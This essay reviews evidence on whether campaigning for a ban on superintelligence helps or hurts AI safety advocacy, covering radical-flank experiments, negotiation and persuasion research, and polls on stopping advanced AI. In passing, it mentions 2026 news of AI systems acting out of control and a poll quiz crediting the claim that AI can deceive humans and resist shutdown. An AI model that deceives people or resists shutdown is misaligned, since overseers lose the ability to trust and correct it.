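Two members of the same team had already studied extreme tactics in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, written by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. The paper reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. The researchers counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property, so a ban campaigner might lose support through rhetoric alone. Political activists in the same project said they would use such tactics because they expected them to win people over.

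*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used invented newspaper articles about two protest groups to test how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In the British study, 485 people read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful main group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful. It was 4.12, half a standard deviation higher, when the other group both harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration at which a security guard was hurt.

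The American study, with 455 people and a campaign against fracking, had different results. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be due to chance, though people who already sympathized with the cause did support it more. Support for the violent group was clearly lower when it appeared beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). Dasch and colleagues suggest the two studies' results may have differed because the American article said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, while the British article mentioned no such history.

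Both groups in the American study wanted to ban fracking, yet participants rated the peaceful group's extremity at only about 2.3 out of 7. So people can see a group that demands a ban as moderate if it behaves moderately, at least when the ban targets a familiar local nuisance. The finding may not apply to superintelligence, which is neither familiar nor local.

The large British effect may not be reliable. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). That result casts doubt on an effect of half a standard deviation, but the sample is too small to rule out one of 0.14, the size Simpson and colleagues found. A study needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

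*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure, or a control condition. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists, the less willing they were to join the climate movement, and the less they favored policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. A more moderate climate group did not benefit. If the sample was divided evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, which was large enough that a benefit of the size Simpson and colleagues reported should have shown up.

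The French result is the worst for radicals in this literature, because support for the policies themselves fell. Other researchers have not found that. Simpson and colleagues saw no drop in support for climate policy among their American participants. In Germany, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people a fictional report of a protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. Support for the protesters' action was 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they stood in a park next to the street and 5.9 when they blocked the street, but support for their demands was the same. The blockade also did not change feelings about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, or people's willingness to vote for any of the main parties.

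The German volunteers leaned left and were mostly men, and they had already seen heavy coverage of activists gluing themselves to roads. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23% remembered it as a blockade. Joly and colleagues concede that one more news report may have been too weak to replace their memories of earlier coverage. Most people don't yet have a comparable picture of AI campaigners, so a first impression could matter more, as Leicht feared. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues, who studied 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. They also found that disruptive protest alienated people from the activists but not from the wider climate movement.

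How moderates respond to radicals may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The benefit disappeared when the moderates endorsed those actions.

If the same holds for AI, a think tank would have to publicly disown a ban campaign to benefit from it. A think tank that considers a ban mistaken can do so honestly, but one whose staff privately want a ban would be doing what Leahy and Gabe call lying. The Austrian moderates, however, were rejecting the radicals' behavior and could still share their aims. If a ban campaign is peaceful, an AI group that disowns it has only its aim to reject.

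### A week on the M25

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just after. The researchers wanted to know whether people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also changed their minds about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

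Public support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (P = 0.007). But they did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, their support for those policies fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. These results are discouraging for a campaigner who wants a policy, such as an incident-reporting law, and not just more support for their organization.

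There was also a hint of polarization. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more if they identified strongly with it. This pattern was clear for overall levels of awareness but not statistically significant for changes over the two weeks, which are the better guide to the blockade's effect.

People were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. It coincided with COP27, the annual United Nations climate conference, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about climate issues in general. Social Change Lab responds that this should also have increased their support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil did not predict such an increase. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because news about the conference could have improved the image of environmental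 groups without changing opinions on particular policies. Asking about both groups together may also have led people to compare them.

### Donations, votes and armed rebels

Haines traced donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022) to test the popular belief that Black radicals had provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the outside sources of money he counted, including individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations and government. Social Change Lab reports that he found white donors gave more to the moderate organizations.

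Haines also pointed to legislation. In a passage that Southern Changes quotes, he noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, when many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws granted what moderate organizations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had long sought. Supporters of an AI ban hope for a very similar sequence, in which radicals frighten Congress and Congress turns to the moderates' long-standing demands.

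Foundations and members of Congress are more like the people AI groups need to persuade than an online survey panel is. But the moderates of the 1960s were also marching, suing and lobbying, and donors and legislators may have been responding to that rather than to the radicals. The radicals differed from the moderates in aims and methods, and Haines thought the threat of violence was part of what had worked, which a petition campaign lacks.

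Comparisons across many movements have not settled whether radical factions help or hurt a cause. According to Dasch and colleagues, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that the presence of an armed group fighting for the same cause had no significant effect on the outcome of mass nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth and Schock also warned that findings about radical flanks tend to reflect "biases of case selection and context". Tompkins found that radical flanks were associated with campaign progress, but also with more repression, including of the campaign's moderates.

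Evidence from elections and polls is also mixed. Omar Wasow found that violent protest over civil rights shifted public discussion toward "social control" and moved white voters toward the Republicans. Farrer and Klein found that the Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place nearby. But Shuman and colleagues estimated that conservatives were more supportive of the Black Lives Matter protesters' policy goals in 2020 when nearby protests had been a mix of violent and nonviolent.

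Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flank effects in 2025, and Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarizes what they found. Radicals usually raise or lower support for moderates, and they are more likely to lower it when they are violent. Moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, but only if people find the radicals' concerns understandable and their actions morally tolerable. Yglesias guessed something similar when he said that an extreme proposal helps milder ones only if it is sensible in itself. The stone-throwers in the climate experiment are an exception, since they helped the moderates anyway. This may be because participants in an experiment read about stone-throwing for only a minute or two, while the public sees injuries, arrests and weeks of angry coverage.

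### From climate groups to AI groups

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AI groups. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after an alleged threat by a Stop AI activist put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown. Most of the evidence relevant to such groups' demands comes from the agenda conditions in Simpson and colleagues' two studies, which is thin for a question this important.

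Participants in the experiments also read about the moderates only minutes after reading about the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge favors contrast. A voter who hears about a ban in March and an audit bill in September may remember only that some people who worry about AI want to shut it down, which would make assimilation more likely. Most of these experiments also used invented groups, so participants had no history with them and no reason to distrust either one.

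All the experiments tested members of the public, and legislators might react differently, in either direction. Congressional staff deal with advocacy groups regularly and should find it easier to tell PauseAI from a think tank, which could make the think tank look more moderate by contrast. But they also have to consider how a vote would look in an opponent's advertisement, which could have the opposite effect. Testing members of Congress would be difficult, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people and Congress has 535 voting members. State legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members in total, would be more practical to test.

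The most serious gap in these experiments is that nobody was trying to make the moderates look bad. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly reverse, if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Their climate study showed a slight sign of this. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people supported them, and once the researchers accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

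German newspapers show how such linking can happen outside a laboratory. Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, whose study Climate Matters also describes, found that media of every kind covered the road-blocking group Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime. They usually covered the demands of Fridays for Future. Right-wing populist outlets, however, tended to treat all climate protest as criminal, so their readers had little chance to notice that Fridays for Future was the moderate group.

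## Experiments on opening with an extreme demand

Some supporters of a ban care more about what governments finally agree to than about how moderate groups look. They expect a campaign that opens by demanding a prohibition to end with stricter rules than one that opens by demanding audits. Researchers have tested versions of this idea in price negotiations and in experiments where a stranger asks for a large favor, is refused, and then asks for a smaller one.

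### First offers as anchors

Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001) reports three negotiation experiments on anchoring, the pull of an opening demand on the final settlement. Whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and first offers strongly predicted the final price. One explanation is that an offer directs attention toward facts that support it. Galinsky writes in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* that a high list price led real estate agents to notice a house's spacious rooms and forget its old furnace, while a low figure led mechanics to dwell on a car's worn belts and ignore its low mileage. A proposal to ban superintelligence might likewise lead a lawmaker to start thinking about what could justify a ban.

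The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that pointed the other way, such as its own target price. Legislators who already know what they want from an AI bill may therefore be hard to anchor.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies. Negotiators who opened ambitiously got better terms than those who opened moderately, by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect. But journals tend to publish striking results, and one correction for this bias cut the estimate to 0.56, with a plausible range from just below zero to 1.19.

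Those gains also apply only to negotiations that ended in a deal. Negotiators who opened ambitiously failed to reach a deal more often (by 0.42 standard deviations), and their counterparts were less satisfied (by 0.40). Fewer studies measured these harms than measured the gains, but the harms held up better after correction for publication bias.

Suppose that 20% of negotiations collapse after a moderate opening. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.42 roughly doubles the odds of failure, so about 35% would collapse after an ambitious opening. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the ambitious opener's completed deals must be worth about 23% more than the moderate opener's (0.80 / 0.65 ≈ 1.23) for the two to do equally well on average.

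Anger is one reason talks fail. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended people and made them walk away. Petrowsky and colleagues later had about 1,050 Americans play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant. The buyer could pay at most $25 million, and the seller opened with a price between $21 million and $36 million. Higher prices made buyers angrier, and that anger explained why they were more pessimistic about the relationship and the chances of a deal. An extreme first offer can also fail to move the other side toward it, according to *When your anchor sinks your boat*.

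A buyer who walks away gives up the chance to buy the plant, but a lawmaker who walks away from talks about AI keeps the existing law, which may be what that lawmaker wanted.

Price negotiations also differ from lawmaking in that a price is a single number. Petrowsky and colleagues found an average first-offer effect of 1.17 when the parties had one issue to settle, 0.35 when they had two, and 0.71 when they had three or more. An AI bill has many issues, including which companies it covers, who inspects them and whether states can go further. It is also unclear what would count as halfway between a prohibition and an incident-reporting rule. Anchoring seems more plausible for the numbers inside a bill. Even if Congress rejected the Sanders-Casar ban, a later debate about penalties could start from the bill's 20-year prison term, or a debate about coverage from its threshold of 10^25 operations.

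### The door in the face

The door-in-the-face technique means asking for something so large that people refuse, then asking for what one wanted all along. Dolinski's *Sequential techniques of social influence* describes the original experiments, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975. Cialdini's team asked students to counsel juvenile offenders for two hours a week over two years, and everyone refused. When the researchers then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, 50% agreed. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. In another group, which heard both options at once and could choose between them, 25% chose the zoo.

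The experiment had only 72 participants, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. If the groups were equal in size, 12 people agreed in the most compliant group and 4 in the least compliant.

Cialdini's team also tested whether simply making two requests would increase agreement. In a later experiment, 54.1% of students agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the two-year commitment. Among students who had first heard a request of the same size, a two-hour museum visit, 33.3% agreed, the same as among those who heard only about the zoo. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated this experiment with 410 people in Cologne. After refusing the large request, 51.3% agreed to the small one, compared with 37.9% of those who heard it alone and 29.6% of those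 who had first heard an equal request. Refusing the large request first thus raised agreement by 13 percentage points over hearing the small request alone, compared with 21 in the original experiment.

The average effect across many studies is modest. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.15 even in the best conditions. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) gives 0.14 for what people agree to do and 0.08 for what they actually do. If half of all people complied overall, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% said yes after a large request and 43% said yes without one. For behavior, the figures would be 54% and 46%. The technique would therefore probably affect what a senator promises in a meeting more than how the senator votes.

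Psychologists still disagree about why opening with an extreme demand works. Cialdini's team thought that people feel obliged to make a concession when the requester has made one. Others think the smaller request looks easier by contrast, or that people feel guilty about refusing a good cause or worry about seeming selfish. Dolinski suspects that several of these motives operate together.

### Whether ban advocacy meets the conditions

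Opening with an extreme demand stops working when a different person makes the smaller request. This is a serious problem for the AI safety movement, because one group usually asks for the ban and another for the modest rule. PauseAI campaigns for a halt, while Gottheimer and Lawler propose voluntary guidelines for AI agents. A representative who has turned PauseAI away has no obligation to Gottheimer, who has not backed down from anything. Casar comes closer to the original setup, because he announced a broad ban and turned to a narrower one two months later.

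Without a concession to repay, an extreme demand can help a milder one only by contrast. The students who could choose between counseling and the zoo give a rough idea of how strong that effect is, because they heard both requests but nobody backed down. Of these students, 25% agreed to the zoo, compared with 17% of those who heard about the zoo alone, but in groups of 24 that is a difference of two people. Some survey experiments on public policy are more encouraging. They found that an extreme proposal makes a milder one on the same side look more centrist and increases support for it. However, the experiments on radical factions found that a radical agenda barely helped moderates.

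Delay also weakens the technique. Dolinski describes a telephone experiment by Cann, Sherman and Elkes in which callers first asked people to stand on a sidewalk counting cars for two hours, then asked them to hand out 15 road safety brochures. Almost 90% agreed to the brochures when callers made the second request immediately, compared with 62% of people who heard only that request. When the callers waited 7 to 10 days, agreement fell to 50%. A later review found no benefit once more than a day had passed between the requests. A lobbyist could ask for a ban and settle for audits within one meeting, but a public campaign for a ban and a vote on an audit bill are usually months apart.

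The other person must also see the requester make a concession, but reviews have found no link between the size of the concession and its effect. If that holds in politics, an advocate who wants audits gains nothing extra by first demanding a ban rather than licensing, as long as both demands would be refused.

Finally, the opening request has to be one that people feel they ought to grant. The technique works for charities but much less well for businesses, perhaps because people don't feel guilty about turning down a business. It can backfire if people find the cause objectionable. Magdalena Paska, whose work Dolinski also describes, asked drivers in a supermarket parking lot to sign a petition to abolish the spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to collect signatures for the petition, they all refused, and only 12.5% then signed it.

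Many lawmakers who oppose a ban think it would be wrong, for example because they believe it would let China take the lead, so they have no reason to feel guilty about refusing. Paska's result should worry ban advocates less than it might seem to, because both of her requests served the same objectionable end, while a lawmaker can consider a ban reckless and still have no objection to testing. Her result is more relevant to lawmakers who see testing as a step toward a ban.

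### Whether the advocates mean it

An opening demand puts less pressure on people who know that the speaker does not expect to get it. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, tested something close to this on 168 female students in France. A volunteer for a food charity asked some of them to help every weekend for a year, and all of those students refused. The volunteer then asked for a single Saturday, and 52.4% agreed, compared with 28.6% of students who heard only the smaller request. Only 31.0% agreed to the Saturday when the volunteer had said in advance that refusing would be understandable, while 73.8% agreed when the volunteer had claimed to find a refusal hard to understand.

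Terrier and colleagues counted promises rather than actions, and students approached by a charity worker in a corridor are easier to embarrass than senators. The result still suggests that an advocate who tells a lawmaker "of course you can't pass a ban" loses most of the benefit of having asked for one. It is also difficult to keep up the pretense in private that the demand is serious if the movement publicly discusses whether demanding a ban will make audits easier to pass, because lawmakers' staff and industry lobbyists can read those discussions.

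Lawmakers may also doubt that a demand is serious even if nobody has admitted to bluffing. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that once a far-right party seems normal, moderate voters doubt its commitment to its extreme positions and punish it less for them. If a well-connected think tank called for a ban, its contacts might similarly assume it was posturing. It would then lose little credibility, but it would also put little pressure on them.

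Most people who call for a ban mean it, and those who think an audit law would leave extinction just as likely have no reason to settle for one. A lawmaker who offers them audits will still face their opposition, and may therefore decide to offer nothing.

People who want a ban and also think audits would help can ask for a ban and accept a law requiring audits without having bluffed. But people who are very pessimistic about AI often doubt that such a law is worth having.

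### Bargaining between factions

Defenders of the strategy can reply that a legislature differs from a conversation between two strangers because its factions bargain with each other. Audits can emerge as a compromise between people who want a ban and people who want no regulation, even if neither group asks for them. On this view, it doesn't matter that one organization demands the ban and another drafts the audit bill.

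The reply is right that a legislature needs no single requester, but lawmakers would feel obliged to repay a concession only if they saw everyone who wants AI regulated as one side that had retreated from a ban to audits. Grouping them this way is the assimilation that moderates fear. Contrast requires lawmakers to see the groups as separate, so the movement cannot count on both contrast and a sense of obligation with the same lawmaker.

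A simple model shows when a ban faction could still change the result. It places every possible AI law on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a ban) and assumes that each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their own position. If current law is at 0 and the legislator with the deciding vote is at 3, that legislator will support any bill below 6 and vote against a ban. A bill at 5 would therefore pass whether or not anyone had demanded a ban.

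The demand makes a difference if it persuades the deciding legislator to move. If they moved to 4, they would accept any bill below 8. It also makes a difference if they fear that doing nothing now will lead to something worse. If they expected inaction to end in a law at 8, they would accept a bill at 7 to prevent it. They would only expect that if a very strict law looked likely to pass eventually, and the Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in the Congress that received it.

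Legislators who support a ban can also bargain with their votes. Suppose a weak bill at 2 cannot pass without them because other members oppose all regulation. They could threaten to vote against it unless its sponsors strengthen it to 4. In this model the threat is a bluff, since a legislator at 10 prefers 2 to 0. Colleagues will believe it only from members who think a weak law is worse than none, perhaps because Congress would consider the problem solved after passing one. Those members might win a stronger bill, but if the sponsors refused to strengthen it, the members would vote down the only bill on offer.

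## What the public says about a ban

Legislators who support a ban have more bargaining power if voters want one too. Public support for a ban in polls depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In one June 2026 survey, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not yet build AI smarter than humans, but only 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to strict safety rules.

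### Polls on stopping advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results, from online interviews with 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, that its proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

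Of these adults, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Some 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

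The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combined the first two groups into a single figure of 64%. This figure fairly measures support for the Statement, which asks for a conditional ban. But fewer than half of the 64% want the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar later proposed. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% had chosen the fastest option, so his 95% seems to include people who would leave development to the market or were unsure.

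The AI Policy Institute, which polls voters on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. One option was a ban under which building AI systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until research had proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. The 82% agreed with a different statement, that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they have shown that they can control it, and 8% disagreed.

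In September 2026, after several weeks of news about AI systems acting out of control, pollsters asked American adults to choose among four options for the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Either side of the debate over a pause can cite this result, since 77% wanted AI stopped or slowed but 70% did not choose to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

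The table lists the results by how many people chose to stop.

| Poll | Option that would stop development | Alternative | Share choosing to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Disagreeing | 82% |
| Fall 2025, adults | No superhuman AI ever, or none until it is controllable and safe | Less restrictive approaches | 64% |
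| June 2026, likely voters | Temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's AI | No regulation | 63% |
| September 2026, adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| June 2026, likely voters | Temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's AI | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the AI pause and superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The firm released the result on September 9, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so respondents were judging a description of the plan rather than the bill itself.

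Two other well-known polls from the same month measured worry about AI rather than support for a ban. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. The 64% matches the Future of Life Institute's figure only by coincidence. Someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly may want nothing stronger than safety testing.

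### Why the answers differ so much

Most of the gap between 63% and 21% comes from the alternative that respondents were offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban. The institute found the same pattern when it asked about local data centers. Voters preferred banning them to having them with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centers whose AI had to meet safety standards, 38% chose an identically worded ban and 47% chose the regulated data centers.

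The question that produced the 21%, however, described regulation favorably, as guardrails that would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons and "from evading human control". Many supporters of a ban want one because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. A voter who took the description at face value had little reason to prefer a ban. The result doesn't show what voters would choose if they thought the guardrails might fail.

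That ban was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would have stopped every system more powerful than those of June 2026. This helps explain why so many voters could prefer guardrails to the ban and also agree that smarter-than-human AI should wait. Since 82% agreed that it should wait and 66% preferred guardrails, at least 48% must have done both (82 + 66 − 100). They may think that a company would demonstrate control through guardrails.

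Safety conditions make a ban easier to support. Anyone who disagrees that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI seems to favor building machines that nobody can control. Agreeing commits people to very little. Someone who would accept a company's own tests as proof of control can agree and be happy with an audit law, while someone who thinks no proof will ever exist can agree and want a permanent ban. The 2025 Statement is just as open-ended, so polls on it will tend to overstate support for any particular law.

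Some respondents also agree with almost anything a pollster proposes. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterward. But among respondents who work in AI, Bryson Gillette reports that 52% supported unrestricted development and that heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least 4% supported both, which is harder to reconcile.

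Pollsters can reduce this problem by making people choose between policies or by giving them more information first. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute poll that used the second method. When asked a short question, 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. When asked a more detailed version, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The added detail seems to have led some undecided people to oppose a slowdown without reducing support for it.

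In April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on a pause. More people supported it than opposed it. Support was slightly lower than in a YouGov poll with a less neutral question, so wording made only a modest difference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts support for the letter's pause at about 60%. The demand was therefore popular with the public from the start, though these polls don't measure how it affected the movement's standing elsewhere.

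### Costs, knowledge and priority

A ban could delay new medicines or let another country take the lead, and voters might support it less if they had these drawbacks in mind. The AI Policy Institute included critics' objections in many of its questions about testing and review, but not in those about a ban. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll did consider some of the benefits they might give up. 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said the same of competing with other countries. These answers don't show whether respondents would accept losing those benefits.

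Two polls on related subjects suggest that people can still support restraint when reminded of foreign rivals. In a Fox News poll of registered voters described by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including that enemies could gain an advantage. Afterward, 74% favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. A ban on advanced AI might be harder to defend against such arguments, because AI could bring voters cures and cheaper services as well as danger.

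Many people also know little about the technology. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, following fixed rules, or replicating the human brain. Only 24% of the 3,304 people in the control group correctly chose prediction, fewer than random guessing would produce.

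In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72% of people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This suggests that support for a ban doesn't come from ignorance, but the quiz was not a neutral test of knowledge. It gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe those things have more reason to want a ban. But people who were more familiar with AI were more likely to support unrestricted development. 46% of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported it, as did 39% of those who used AI daily.

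These polls also don't show how much people care, which is a more serious weakness for a campaigner. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all. Three years later, 73% told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about human survival. Worry has probably grown, but the questions were also worded differently, and people more readily call themselves "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen than say they worry about it.

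Battiston and colleagues had a better measure because they tested whether people would act. They offered respondents a choice of petitions on AI and automation, and almost 43% said they intended to sign one. When the survey ended and a link took them to the real petition on Change.org, only about 3% of the sample signed. If support for a ban dropped off similarly, 64% of adults would favor one but fewer than 5% would spend two minutes supporting it. That could still be more than 10 million Americans, enough for a campaign that needs letters to Congress, but a senator who has to guess how many people will base their vote on the issue would have much less to fear from them.

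### Experiments with messages about danger

Polls describe what people already think, while experiments can show whether a message changes their minds.

Critics of the AI safety movement have long argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe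 did.

Many groups that might support a ban, such as unions and civil rights groups, care mainly about AI's present harms. The experiments give them little reason to fear that a campaign about extinction will draw attention away from those harms. But the experiments don't show how these groups, or anyone else, would react to a demand for a ban.

In the experiment in Germany, Italy and the United States, which was also preregistered, Battiston and colleagues tested political messages about jobs. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers from AI and automation. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the balanced one,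 the politician said that the future was uncertain, and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Results were similar in all three countries, so the demand for government action extends beyond the United States.

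The balanced statement increased demand for government intervention, but people who read either it or the optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why politicians have hesitated to take up the issue. Of the people who actually signed on Change.org, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. This suggests that a purely alarming message is not the best way to gather signatures, at least on jobs. Fear of extinction might affect people differently, and the study ended before the AI incidents of 2026.

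Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study on catastrophic risk itself. He had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four texts. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion is easy to influence, but the study can't establish that. It had no control group, 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives, and he asked people whether the text had changed their views instead of measuring those views before and after.

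One of Wilson's four texts cited the 2023 open letter, which called for a worldwide pause, as evidence that experts are worried. If hearing about a pause put readers off, that text should have ranked last on concern and support for regulation, but it ranked in the middle on both. With about 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance, and Wilson didn't ask what readers thought of the letter's signatories.

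### Trust in the people who ask

People can support a ban without trusting those who campaign for one. A voter may agree that nobody should build superintelligence and still regard the protesters outside OpenAI as cranks. Another may respect a professor who recommends a ban but think the professor is wrong.

The available polls measure trust only in broad groups. When the Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked whom people would trust most for guidance on AI safety, 69% named either international bodies or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits. About one in five trusted nobody. People trusted AI companies much less, and in Quinnipiac's poll 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Many people distrust politicians on AI too. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said that neither party could be trusted to handle it well.

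These results favor a ban campaign led by scientists over one led by politicians. But according to Bryson Gillette, the people who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were also the most likely to trust nobody on AI safety. Some of them may want a ban because they don't believe anyone who promises to make AI safe, and they may be just as suspicious of a nonprofit with wealthy donors. Any campaign that assumes the 64% are on its side could therefore be badly mistaken.

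The evidence on claim (c), that ban advocacy lowers the public's trust, is indirect. None of these polls measured opinions of PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute or ban advocates in general, and none of these experiments measured how a demand for a ban affects trust in the speaker.

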